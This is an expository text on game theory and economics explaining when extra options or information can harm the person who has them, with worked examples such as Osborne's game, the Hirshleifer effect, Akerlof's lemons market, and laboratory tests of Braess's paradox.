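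The baker can burn bread for free whenever he likes, but this protects him only if he does it before the price forms. At any fixed price, he has free disposal and the menu proof applies, so extra loaves can't hurt him. At a price of 1, for instance, he could turn 20 loaves into 10 loaves and 10 cheeses, twice as much of each as he gets by starting with 10 loaves. But the price is 1 only when he has 10 loaves, and having 20 lowers it to 0.17. Once the market has settled there, burning a loaf only loses him the 0.17 of a cheese he could have sold it for.

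The assumption that he takes the price as given is questionable for the only baker in town. A shrewder baker might keep his 20 loaves and offer only 10. That works only if the cheesemaker doesn't wait for the other 10, and she has a good reason to wait if she can see them on his shelves. She would have no such reason if he had burnt them, because he couldn't sell them later.

With a thousand such bakers and a thousand such cheesemakers, the price would still be 0.17, and traders could reasonably take it as given. But no single baker could gain by burning his bread. One who burned 10 of his 20 loaves would hardly move the price, and he would end up with about 1.46 of each good instead of 2.93. The bakers would all gain if every one of them burned 10 loaves. A large trader may therefore pay to get rid of his own goods, like Anna with her ability to attack, while small traders are like the drivers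 and would pay only to have everyone's stocks cut. In either case, buyers and sellers need to respond only to the price and don't have to know who owns what.

Like the baker, a whole country can be made worse off by an added option. In 1958 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati described "immiserizing growth", in which a country becomes more productive and ends up poorer. Suppose a country exports 100 sacks of coffee at a price of 10 and spends the 1,000 it earns on imports. Better farming raises the crop to 120 sacks at no extra cost, but the country is such a large supplier that the price falls to 8, and it now earns only 960. The price can fall far enough to outweigh the extra sales only if the country is a large supplier of something that foreigners don't buy much more of when it gets cheaper. A small exporter that grows 20% more coffee sells it at the old price and earns 20% more.

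The growth doesn't have to hurt even the large exporter. Its government could limit exports to 100 sacks and burn the other 20, and the country would earn 1,000 as before. No farmer would do this alone, since a sack still sells for 8, so the remedy works only if someone controls total exports and foreign buyers respond to the coffee on the market rather than to stored coffee. If the government stores the 20 sacks instead of burning them, buyers who know about the store may expect it to sell them eventually, and the price can fall before it does.

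## Models in which information hurts the person who has it

A signal gives an agent more plans to choose from. An added act can hurt the agent if other people respond to it, so we should expect that an added plan can too.

### A player who does worse by knowing

Wheeler describes a two-player game by Martin Osborne with two equally likely states. Player 1 can trust Player 2 or play safe, and Player 2 can choose L, M or R. Osborne writes some of the payoffs as multiples of a small number ε. When ε is 1/4, the payoffs are as follows, with Player 1's first.

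| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 1, Player 1 plays safe | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.75 |
| State 2, Player 1 trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| State 2, Player 1 plays safe | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 |

Playing safe gives Player 1 a payoff of 1 whatever happens. Trusting gives him 2 if Player 2 plays L and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets the same payoff from L in both states. R gives her more than L in State 1 and nothing in State 2, while M gives her nothing in State 1 and more than L in State 2.

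If neither player knows the state, M and R are guesses that are right half the time. If Player 1 trusts Player 2, each guess gives her 1.5 on average, while L gives her 2. If he plays safe, each guess gives her 0.375 on average, while L gives her 0.5. So she plays L, he trusts her, and both get 2.

Now suppose Player 2 learns the state for free, and Player 1 knows that she has. In State 1 she prefers R to L whatever he does, because R gives her 3 instead of 2 or 0.75 instead of 0.5, depending on his choice. In State 2 she prefers M to L for the same reason. Player 1 can no longer expect L in either state, so he plays safe. He gets 1 and she gets 0.75, which is 1 less for him and 1.25 less for her than if she had not learned the state.

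She can still ignore what she has learned by playing L in both states, but this no longer gets her 2. Let *p* be the probability that he trusts her. Playing L gives her an expected payoff of 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and using her knowledge gives her 3*p* + 0.75(1 − *p*), which is 50% more. For any fixed *p*, then, the information helps her, as Good's theorem implies. But he trusts her only if he expects L, and once she knows the state she has a reason to play something else, so *p* falls from 1 to 0. L would then get her only 0.5, so she does better to use what she knows and take 0.75.

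Her new plan, R in State 1 and M in State 2, has the same effect here as B had for Row. If she learned the state in secret, he would keep trusting her and she would get 3. Neyman proved in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991) that secret information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. If she doesn't know the state but he thinks the probability that she does is above one half, he plays safe and she gets 0.5, less than she would get if she did know.

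A little information can be worse for Player 2 than a lot. Suppose she gets a signal that is right with the same probability in both states. She will follow it only if it is right more than two thirds of the time, so a 60% signal changes nothing and both players still get 2. She follows a 70% signal, so Player 1 plays safe and she gets 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53. More accuracy then raises her payoff, but even a perfect signal gets her only 0.75. The 60% signal is a garbling of the 70% one, so by Blackwell's theorem no lone decision-maker could do better with it than with the 70% signal. Player 2, however, does nearly four times as well with the 60% signal, as long as Player 1 knows which signal she has.

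According to *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, an early paper on the subject, competitors are part of a decision-maker's environment and may act differently when she investigates another part of it. States and acts may then no longer be independent. In Osborne's game, whether Player 2 learns the state does not affect how likely each state is, but it does affect Player 1's move, which Player 2 is also uncertain about.

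A well-informed player can even do worse than a badly informed rival. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, show this for some global games, models in which players observe an underlying condition, such as the strength of a currency, with some error. The better-informed player may know exactly how strong the currency is and still be less sure of what his rival will do than the rival is of what he will do.

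### A forecast that comes too early

Information can also do harm when nobody is trying to outguess anyone else. Two farmers each have a field. One will harvest 100 sacks and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks he gets, so 100 sacks give him a utility of 10. A farmer who relies on his own field has an expected utility of 5. If they agree beforehand to split the harvest, each is certain to get 50 sacks, which gives him a utility of about 7.1.

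Now suppose an accurate public forecast arrives before they have signed anything. The farmer with the good field has no reason to share, so one of them gets a utility of 10 and the other gets 0. Before hearing the forecast, each has an expected utility of only 5. Together they would give up as much as half the harvest to prevent the forecast, because splitting the remaining 50 sacks equally would give each of them 25, which is also worth 5.

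Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described it for markets, where news can change the value of what people own before they can trade. He called the added danger "distributive risk" and concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

The farmer with the bad field would gladly ignore the forecast. The other farmer could ignore it too, but he would lose 50 sacks by doing so, and both farmers must sign the agreement.

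The forecast harms the farmers only if it comes before they sign, because it can't undo insurance they already have. Hirshleifer thought signing first was the more realistic order for markets, because people trade continually and have usually adjusted to what they already know. Genetic tests also raise the question of timing for people who have not yet bought insurance. A forecast may also increase the harvest, for example by letting the farmers move seed to the better field. Any increase is a gain if the forecast comes after they sign, but if it comes before, the total harvest has to double to 200 sacks to leave them as well off as they were with insurance and no forecast.

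Each farmer would still like to be the only one to see the forecast. He could sign if his field was going to fail and refuse if it wasn't, which would give him an average utility of about 8.5. In Hirshleifer's own example, everyone in a community has a claim to 200 units of corn if one state occurs and to 80 if the other does. Someone who secretly learns that the first state is coming can sell his claim to the 80, buy more claims to corn in the first state, and end up with about 333 units. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and each person ends up with the 200 units he already had a claim to. So people may spend a lot on forecasts that are worth nothing to them as a group.

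The farmer who has seen the forecast loses his advantage if his neighbour finds out that he has seen it. She can then work out that he will sign only if his own field is about to fail, in which case hers is the good one and she would be giving away 50 sacks. She refuses, and both are back to an average of 5.

### Cars that nobody will buy

George Akerlof's 1970 study of the used-car market, which Wheeler calls a classic example, depends on the same inference. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000 to a dealer, and is worth 50% more to a buyer. If neither knows the car's quality, it is worth $5,000 on average to the dealer and $7,500 to the buyer. They can trade at the midpoint, $6,250, and each gains $1,250 on average.

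Now suppose the dealer knows what each car is worth, and the buyer knows that he does. If she offers $6,000, he will sell only the cars worth less than that to him. These are worth $3,000 to him on average, and so $4,500 to her, which means she loses an average of $1,500. She loses at any other price too, because the cars he is willing to sell are worth on average only three quarters of the price to her. She therefore buys nothing, even though almost every car on the lot is worth more to her than to him.

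The dealer's expertise has cost him $1,250 a car. Ignoring it would mean selling a car for $6,250 even when he knew it was worth $9,000 to him, and the buyer has no reason to think he would do that. If she wrongly believed that he couldn't tell good cars from bad, he could keep the best ones, sell the rest at $6,250, and gain about $1,950 on average.

The players, farmers and dealers are in the same position. The table shows what each informed person gets on average.

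| | Stays ignorant | Informed, and others know it | Informed in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 in Osborne's game | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Farmer | 7.1 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Car dealer's gain | $1,250 | $0 | $1,950 |

Dealers usually address the problem by certifying their cars and backing the certification with a warranty, which gives buyers the dealer's information. Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as buyers would also work. In this example, either remedy restores the dealer's average gain of $1,250. With certification, for instance, a car worth $4,000 to the dealer and $6,000 to the buyer sells for $5,000.

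### Seeing a rival's move

Information can also be about what another player has done. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 40 units, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600.

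If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm makes 60 units and the second firm's best response is to make 30. The price falls to 30, so the first firm earns 1,800 and the second earns 900. The second firm would like the first to believe that it will make 40 units whatever it sees. But if it made 40 after the first firm had made 60, the price would fall to 20 and the second firm would earn only 800. As Bertschinger and colleagues put it, the follower "cannot credibly ignore" the information. Seeing the first firm's output therefore lowers the second firm's profit by 700 and raises the first firm's by 200.

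Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples of almost every possible pattern. Information can help everyone, only the player who gets it, or only the player who doesn't, as with the two firms. It can also hurt both players, as in Osborne's game. They find such effects even in coordination games, where one might expect public information to help players match their choices. They don't regard these effects as a paradox. In their view, what matters in a game is what players know about one another's knowledge.

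### How common the harm is

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost every game allows some small change that gives a player more information and a lower payoff. They describe a game by a list of numbers, which can include the error rates of the players' signals, and study small changes to those numbers. One direction of change increases a player's information fastest, and one increases her equilibrium payoff fastest. Unless these directions are the same, some small change increases her information and lowers her payoff. Similarly, if a hillside rises to the north-east and the air gets warmer towards the north, a walker who heads west and slightly north gets both warmer and lower.

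The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it also holds for people deciding alone. Suppose the driller thinks that the two fields are equally likely to have oil. The 80% survey is then worth 8 to him, and looking for a seep is worth 7.5. But looking for a seep provides more information by Claude Shannon's standard measure, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty. It provides about 0.31 bits, and the survey provides about 0.28. If the driller swaps the survey for the seep, he gets more information and a lower payoff, even though he has no rival. This doesn't contradict Good, who compared looking with not looking, or Blackwell, because the survey is not a garbling of the seep.

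Bertschinger and colleagues make the same point about Blackwell's theorem, which covers only changes that add or remove noise. In a game, even those changes can do harm. Player 2 loses most of her payoff when her signal improves from 60% to 70%, a change that only removes noise. This example is better evidence of strategic harm than the general theorem.

Since nearly every game has some harmful change, Bertschinger and colleagues suggest asking what share of the possible changes are harmful. They also ran numerical experiments on a game like the one with the two firms, in which the second mover sees a noisy signal of the first mover's choice. Making the signal slightly more informative could help both players, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense, depending on how noisy it was initially.

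### Selling silence

If information can hurt people, someone outside the game can use it as a threat. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study a "maven" who does not play but knows something that matters to the players and decides what to tell them. Some of his messages leave the players in a game with only one equilibrium. The outcomes he can bring about in this way form the "inducible set", and the paper gives a formula for the value of his information in terms of this set.

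In Osborne's game, a maven who knew the state could leave both players with a payoff of 2 by saying nothing. If he told Player 2 the state in front of Player 1, her payoff would fall to 0.75 and Player 1's to 1. If they believed he would do this unless they paid him, she would pay up to 1.25 for his silence and Player 1 would pay up to 1. A hint that was right just over two thirds of the time would be an even stronger threat to her, because it would leave her with little more than 0.5. She wouldn't have to pay anything if she could make it impossible for him to tell her.

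### Refusing to learn

Strategic ignorance means declining information because of how others would respond to one's having it. Player 2, the car dealer and the second firm would all gain by it if they could make it stick. (Many participants in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, a laboratory experiment, seem to have understood this.)

Clara and David have to divide $10. Each claims a whole number of dollars. If the claims total $10 or less, each gets what they claimed. Otherwise, they both get nothing. Clara goes first and leaves her claim in a sealed envelope.

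If David is going to open the envelope before making his own claim, Clara should ask for $9. He can then get only $1 or nothing, so he will take the $1. If he can't open it, asking for $9 is risky, because he will make his claim without knowing hers. Suppose they both expect an even split. Then each claims $5, and neither could gain by claiming anything else. In that case, being able to see her claim would reduce David's share from $5 to $1. Not seeing it stops Clara from dictating the division, but it doesn't guarantee him half, since almost any other division is also an equilibrium if both of them expect it.

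Clara has to know that he won't look. If he burns the envelope in private, she will already have asked for $9, and his claim of $5 will leave them both with nothing.

A promise from David not to open the envelope isn't enough either. Once Clara has sealed it, nothing he does can change what is inside. He is now a lone decision-maker, so Good's theorem applies to him, and looking can only help. Clara can see this too. Suppose she thinks he will look with probability *p* and will otherwise claim $5. Asking for $9 is then worth 9*p* dollars to her, while asking for $5 gets her $5 either way, so she asks for $9 if *p* is above 5/9. To get his $5, David needs an arrangement he can't go back on, such as having a lawyer hold the envelope until he has made his claim.

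Schelling's house buyer faced the same two requirements, but a bet is easier to show than ignorance. Someone can prove he knows a secret by telling it, but if he says he doesn't know it, he may be lying. A dealer who had inspected every car on his lot would also say he hadn't, so a dealer would be more convincing if he had never had a chance to inspect them.

Player 2 also has to refuse the information before learning the state, because it can't be unlearned the way Row could destroy B after she had been given it. And people who refuse information lose its ordinary uses along with its strategic drawbacks. For example, a dealer who never looks at his cars will sell more of them but won't find the ones with bad brakes.

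## Games in which the guarantee survives

Player 2 in Osborne's game loses by learning the state because Player 1 notices that she has learned it and his best reply hurts her. The single-agent guarantee holds if he doesn't notice, or if no change in his play can make her worse off than before. He won't notice if she learns the state in secret. In a game of pure conflict, his reply can't make her worse off, and a shared interest also protects her up to a point.

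### Secret information

Player 2 gets 2 when she is ignorant and 0.75 when she is openly informed. These cases differ both in what she knows and in what Player 1 believes she knows. Neyman argued that to compare them properly, we have to put both inside one larger "compounded game".

For Osborne's game, we can build the larger game by adding a chance event at the start. With probability λ, Player 2 learns the state, and otherwise she learns nothing. Player 1 knows λ but not whether Player 2 has learned the state. We can then compare an informed Player 2 with an uninformed one within a single equilibrium.

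The informed Player 2 always does at least as well as the uninformed one. Player 1 cannot tell them apart, so he trusts both with the same probability. The informed Player 2 can therefore copy whatever the uninformed one does, and Good's theorem applies to her as it does to the driller. The argument holds for any payoffs and any number of other players, and it also applies to a secret act, such as Row's hidden B.

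Suppose Player 1 only suspects that Player 2 has the extra option, and let λ be the probability he assigns to her having it. Trusting her is worth 2(1 − λ) to him and playing safe is worth 1, so he trusts her only if λ is below one half.

| Probability λ that she knows | Player 1 | Her payoff if she doesn't know | Her payoff if she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Trusts | 2 | 3 |
| Above 1/2 | Plays safe | 0.5 | 0.75 |

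Neyman's theorem compares payoffs within a row, and in both rows knowing the state raises her payoff by 50%. The theorem doesn't rule out a move down a row, which happens when Player 1 becomes more suspicious. If he is already suspicious enough to play safe, she has no reason to stay ignorant, because his suspicion lowers her payoff whether or not she knows the state.

A limited chance of learning the state can even be better for her than none. She averages 2(1 − λ) + 3λ, or 2 + λ, if λ is below one half and Player 1 knows its value. With a 40% chance of learning the state, she averages 2.4, compared with 0.75 when she is certain to learn it and Player 1 knows this.

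A player may not need to keep her learning secret if she is too small to affect the others. Yang (2018), in *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information*, distinguishes overt learning, which becomes common knowledge, from covert learning, which leaves the other players' strategies unchanged. In models with a continuum of players, where each one is negligible, the distinction disappears because nobody adjusts to a single player. One baker among a thousand can openly learn tomorrow's weather without changing the price of bread. This holds only if people respond to the group's overall behavior rather than to individuals. A car dealer in a city with a thousand dealers still loses his customer when she finds out that he knows more than she does.

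Secrecy restores the single-agent guarantee only if the theorem's other conditions also hold. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* starts with a game much like Osborne's, where secrecy helps because a player's decision to learn no longer affects the probabilities she assigns to her opponent's moves.

In another of Liu's games, the players know only that a particular probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and they follow the cautious gamma-maximin rule. Player 1 would rather have less information even if Player 2 never finds out. As with the two urns, this is because of dilation, which secrecy does not prevent.

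### Pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, a new option can't hurt its owner, even if the opponent sees it. The fugitive at the river is playing such a game if he cares only about surviving and his pursuer cares only about killing him. Suppose the pursuer never misses on the bridge she is watching, and the rocks and cobras are as deadly as before. The table shows the best chance of survival he can guarantee himself by choosing a bridge at random with suitable probabilities.

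| Open bridges | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Cobra | 0 |
| Cobra and rocky | 0.42 |
| Cobra, rocky and safe | 0.60 |

The pursuer knows about every bridge that opens and changes her plans each time, but he still gains. With all three open, he takes the safe bridge least often, about 30% of the time, because she watches it most. A fourth bridge on which nine in ten people died would leave his chance at 0.60, since he would never use it.

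To prove this in general, let *x* be a way of choosing from the player's menu *M*, possibly at random, and let *y* be a way for the opponent to choose from hers. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the player's expected payoff, the most he can guarantee is

*V*(*M*) = maxₓ minᵧ *u*(*x*, *y*).

Now let *N* be a menu that contains all of *M*. Every *x* he could use with *M* is still available, and its minimum is the same because the opponent's menu hasn't changed. He now maximizes over a larger set, so *V*(*N*) ≥ *V*(*M*). John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies when both menus are finite, implies that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the player *V*, so his equilibrium payoff can't fall either.

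Half of this proof holds in every game. The payoff a player can guarantee never falls when she gains options, and she never gets less than that in equilibrium, because she could switch to the strategy that guarantees it. She can therefore lose from a new option only if she was previously getting more than she could guarantee. Row was getting 3 and Anna was getting 2, though each could guarantee only 0, and both depended on someone else choosing not to hurt them. The fugitive was getting no more than he could guarantee, because his pursuer was already making his payoff as low as she could.

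Seeman uses similar reasoning to show that a player in a zero-sum game can't end up worse off if we raise his payoffs in every cell, however we change his opponent's payoffs. He can keep playing his old strategy, which guaranteed him at least his old payoff whatever the opponent did.

The conflict has to be complete, though. In one of Seeman's examples, the two players' prizes always add up to 6, but Player 1 pays a fee of 1.5 to use one of his acts and Player 2 pays 3.5 to use one of hers. If we abolish Player 1's fee, his equilibrium payoff falls from 2.5 to 2. He uses the act that is now free every time, so Player 2 gains by paying her fee every time for the reply that hurts him. The fees make the conflict incomplete, because the money she spends doesn't go to him.

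Many contests fail the condition in the same way. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) discusses a game in which two people guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, they get $2 each. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second guesser names the other colour, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name it and get $2 each. They compete for the $6, but they also share an interest in naming different colours.

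### Information in zero-sum games

A signal enlarges a player's menu of plans, so the proof for menus also applies to information. Suppose one of two bridges has rotted and will collapse under the fugitive, and each is equally likely to be the rotten one.

| Who knows which bridge is sound | Fugitive's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 |
| Only the fugitive, and the pursuer knows that he knows | 1/2 |
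| Only the pursuer | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

If he alone finds out, his chance of escaping doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, even though the pursuer knows that he has found out. But a public warning sign would reduce his chance from 1/4 to 0, because the pursuer would read it too. The guarantee covers only information that one player receives, not information that both receive.

*Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* proves that each player in such games gains from knowing more. It also shows that the value of information always has a form of concavity. Any function with both properties is the value function of some zero-sum game, so every other general property of the value of information follows from these two.

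Comparing two situations is harder when both players' information differs between them. Olivier Gossner and Jean-François Mertens posed this problem, and *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games* (Peski, 2008) solved it with Blackwell's idea of garbling. Situation *X* is at least as good for the fugitive as situation *Y* in every zero-sum game exactly when we can make the two identical by adding noise to his signal in *X* and to the pursuer's signal in *Y*.

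One direction is easy to check. Adding noise to his own signal can't help him, so *X* is at least as good for him as the situation where the two meet. Adding noise to her signal can't hurt him, so that situation is at least as good for him as *Y*. The condition doesn't rank "both know" against "neither knows". He prefers that neither knows when the pursuer has a gun, but he would want the sign if she had no bullets.

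### Common interests

Suppose all the players get the same payoff. Some joint plan, meaning one strategy for each player, gives them the highest payoff they can reach. That plan is an equilibrium because no player can raise the common payoff above its maximum by switching strategies. If a player gets an extra act or signal, all the old joint plans are still available, so the best equilibrium can't get worse.

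Players with the same interests may not reach the best equilibrium. Suppose two friends can meet only at the station, and meeting there is worth 5 to each. Then a café opens where meeting would be worth 6 to each, while missing each other is worth 0. Both going to the café is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the station. In a third equilibrium, each friend independently goes to the station with probability 6/11 and to the café otherwise. They often miss each other, so their average payoff is about 2.7, which is less than they got before the café opened, even though neither wants to exploit the other.

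Information can go to waste for the same reason. *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information* (Brooks, Du and Haberman, 2024) gives an example in which two players each choose 0 or 1. There are two equally likely states. In the first, both players receive a payoff of 1 if their choices match, and in the second, they do if their choices differ. Each player privately sees a signal of 0 or 1, and the two signals match in the first state and differ in the second. Either signal alone reveals nothing about the state, but if both players choose the number they see, they always succeed. Yet if each expects the other to choose 0 regardless of the signal, neither gains by using their own, and they succeed half the time, as they would without signals.

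For this reason, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, call one set of signals better than another if the players' highest equilibrium payoff is at least as high with it. They get results like Blackwell's, in which the worse signals are a garbled version of the better ones. What counts as garbling depends on the solution concept, which specifies the joint plans the players can reach. Their standard is reasonable for a team that can agree on a plan beforehand but too generous for strangers.

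The guarantee doesn't require identical payoffs. It holds whenever, with the extra information, some joint plan gives every player the most they could get under any plan. This plan is an equilibrium because no player can do better than their maximum. The players can also ignore the information, so every outcome they could reach without it is still available, and none of those outcomes is better for anyone. A lone decision-maker always meets this condition, and so do business partners who split the profits 90 to 10 and care about nothing else.

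A weaker condition is not enough in general. For any range of possible payoffs in which the players disagree about which outcome is best, there is a game with that range in which giving the players more information can hurt one of them. That player prefers some equilibrium without the information to every equilibrium with it.

Private effort is often enough to create such a disagreement. Seeman describes two students who get the same mark on a ten-question assignment, with one point for each question that either of them solves. Each question takes the stronger student effort equivalent to 0.1 points. The same is true of the weaker student for the first seven questions, but each further question takes effort equivalent to 1.1 points, so the weaker student would never solve more than seven. In the only equilibrium, the stronger student solves all ten and gets a payoff of 9, while the weaker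 one does nothing and gets 10. If the weaker student becomes as quick as the stronger one, a second equilibrium appears with the roles reversed, in which the improved student gets 9.

### Mixed motives

The guarantee is most at risk when players' interests partly align and partly conflict, and players can see what the others know or can do. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives an example with two rock bands visiting the same city. Each can play today or tomorrow. A storm will come on one of the two days, and we can assume each day is equally likely. A band earns $2.6 million if it plays alone on the dry day and $1 million if both bands play that day. It loses $100,000 if it plays alone in the storm and $300,000 if both bands do.

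If neither band has a forecast, they can play on different days, and neither would want to switch. The table shows their average profits in this case and in two others.

| Who knows when the storm will come | Band 1 | Band 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Band 1, and Band 2 knows that it knows | $1.8 million | $0.45 million |
| Both | $1 million | $1 million |

Each band would like to be the only one with a forecast, but a public forecast costs each band $250,000 because it sends both to the dry day. The forecast would help if they had failed to coordinate, because bands that chose their days by tossing coins would average only $800,000 each.

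In games with mixed motives, information can hurt the player who has it if other players know about it, but whether it does depends on the payoffs. Band 1 gains from its forecast even though Band 2 knows about it, because Band 2 can do nothing useful with that knowledge.

### Why more information can leave fewer good outcomes

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, explain the harm by separating two effects of information. It lets players match their actions to the state, which makes more outcomes possible. But it also adds incentive constraints, the conditions an outcome must meet so that no player has a reason to deviate from it.

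Both effects appear in Osborne's game. When Player 2 doesn't know the state, Player 1 can count on her to play L because it is her best move on average. Once she knows the state, he can count on L only if it is her best move in both State 1 and State 2. It is her best move in neither, so they lose the outcome that gave them 2 each.

A lone agent also faces the extra conditions, but they don't hurt her because nobody else's behaviour depends on whether she meets them. When players' interests are fully shared, the best joint plan automatically meets every condition, so Bergemann and Morris point out that only the first effect occurs in such games, not the second. In a zero-sum game, a player gains nothing by committing himself in advance, so new information that makes commitment harder doesn't hurt him.

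New acts add constraints in the same way. When T was Row's only act, Column could count on it whatever her payoffs. After she gained B, he could count on T only if it gave her at least as high a payoff as B, which it didn't. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner 2010) shows that gaining strategies and gaining information are equivalent. More information gives a player more strategies, and whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, the difference can be represented as a gain in information. Theorems about when more information hurts therefore also apply to extra strategies.

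The constraints also explain why Blackwell's theorem doesn't extend directly to games. In his proof, someone with a better signal can imitate a worse one by adding noise. Player 2 can do this too, but Player 1 has to believe that she will, and she would always rather use what she knows. According to Brooks and colleagues, Gossner identified in 2000 the kind of imitation that does work in games, which he called "faithful reproduction". Each player adds noise independently, and must be unable to learn anything more about the state or the others' noisy signals from the details that the noise hides. The pair with matching or differing numbers can faithfully reproduce ignorance, because when one of them ignores the signals, the other's signal is useless. If one set of signals can faithfully reproduce another, every equilibrium outcome under the second is also possible under the first, though the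 first may have worse ones too.

Other orders rank information by its effect on which outcomes can occur, and a higher rank need not make anyone better off. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) imagine an outsider who can tell the players anything more about the state and about one another's signals. They define an order under which the outsider always has fewer outcomes to choose from when the players are better informed, because such players are harder to influence.

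Lagziel and colleagues instead rank forecasters who make public announcements. One forecaster dominates another if, in every game and for any way the other might announce, she can produce exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The sets must match because a forecaster can't choose which equilibrium the players will reach, and a larger set might include a bad one. A forecaster who can predict the storm dominates one who can predict nothing, since she can always keep quiet. If the two bands have already settled on different days, each earns $250,000 more when she keeps quiet than when she announces her forecast.

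## Laboratory experiments on added routes and chosen ignorance

In the models, an added option does harm only if people respond to it in a particular way, such as when drivers crowd onto the new link or Clara asks for $9 because she knows David will open the envelope. Experimenters can test such predictions by having people play the game and paying them according to the result. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, everyone can agree on the equilibrium, which is rarely true of a real road or negotiation. But researchers who study Braess's paradox this way choose a network that has it, so they can learn how people behave on such roads but not how common those roads are.

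### Eighteen drivers and a free link

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested a small version of Braess's network. It had two wide roads, which cost each user 210 points regardless of traffic, and two narrow roads, which cost each user 10 points for every person on them. Without a link, 18 people should split evenly between two routes, each made of one wide and one narrow road, and each person should pay 90 + 210 = 300. With a free link, using both narrow roads is best whatever the others do, as on Braess's roads, so all 18 should take them and pay 180 + 180 = 360.

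Some groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and others played in the reverse order, which made no difference to the routes people chose. The number using the link rose slowly towards 18, and traffic continued to fluctuate from round to round. Paid players converged on the equilibrium routes "despite sustaining a sharp decline in earnings", so the paradox did not weaken with experience, as Rapoport and colleagues had thought it might.

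The best route in such a simple network is fairly easy to find. In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2010) used a harder network with four routes, then added two free links that created two more routes. In equilibrium, 6 people take one of the new routes, 12 take the other, and nobody uses the old ones. Each trip costs 240 points, compared with 190 without the links. Neither new route is always best, because each becomes worse than an old route if too many people choose it.

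The participants were 180 students at the University of Arizona, in ten groups of 18. Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without them. In each round, students received 290 points minus the cost of their trip. They earned $15.57 on average, plus $5 for turning up. After each round, five of the groups saw how many people had taken each route and what they had earned, while students in the other five saw only the results for their own route.

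| | Saw all routes | Saw own route only | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the new routes, rounds 51–60 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 18 |
| Points per round with the links, rounds 1–10 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 50 |
| Points per round with the links, rounds 51–60 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 50 |
| Points per round without the links, rounds 51–60 | 90.6 | 95.2 | 100 |

In the groups that saw every route, about half the students took a new route in the first round, and nearly 16 of the 18 did by the last. By then the links had cut earnings by about 40%. The drop was this large partly because Gisches and Rapoport set the payment at 290 points so that the links would halve earnings in equilibrium. The cost of a trip rose by only 18% to 20%, less than the predicted 26%.

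A minority of students made most of the trips still taken on the old routes. In the groups that saw every route, 43 of the 90 students never took an old route in the last ten rounds, and another 17 did so at most twice. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that some of the others were trying to lead their group back to the old routes. Some may also have stayed on the old routes because doing so cost them little. When everyone else takes the new routes, an old route can cost as little as 250 points, compared with 240 for a new one. That 10-point difference was worth about 17 cents, and only 12 of the 120 rounds counted towards pay.

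A group that plays together for 60 rounds could in theory escape the paradox by keeping to the old routes and threatening to slow the trips of anyone who used a link. None of the ten groups managed this, but the students weren't allowed to talk to one another, so drivers who can organise might do better.

Students who saw everyone's routes earned less than those who saw only their own, by about 10% with the links and 3% without them. With the links, the extra information seems to have helped students find the new routes sooner, which lowered the whole group's earnings sooner. This can't explain the 3% gap without the links, where there was no harmful route to find. There were only five groups of each kind, and the statistical test treats the 18 members of a group as independent, so it overstates the evidence for the difference.

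Other laboratories have found the paradox too, though often in a weaker form. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, found that a new link reduced people's payoffs, as predicted. Traffic was close to equilibrium but differed from it in systematic ways, which they could reproduce with a simple model of people repeating choices that had worked well. They also tested the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, in which improving a road attracts drivers from another route until the improvement no longer saves anyone time. In this test too, drivers' adjustments undid the initial gains.

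Traffic information, like a new road, can raise total travel costs. In *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, 12 groups of 12 people chose routes with and without information about conditions along the way. The information significantly raised total travel costs in 11 of the 12 groups. It also made costs less variable, so drivers who care more about arriving on time than about their average trip might still want it.

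### Refusing to see a demand

Drivers can fall into Braess's paradox without understanding it, but to gain by refusing information, a person has to see that the information would hurt him. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people see this in a game like Clara and David's. Pairs of people at the University of Copenhagen divided 100 points, worth about $3.60, and got nothing if their claims added up to more than 100. The 254 participants kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a random partner each round. They earned about $31 on average, including $9 for turning up.

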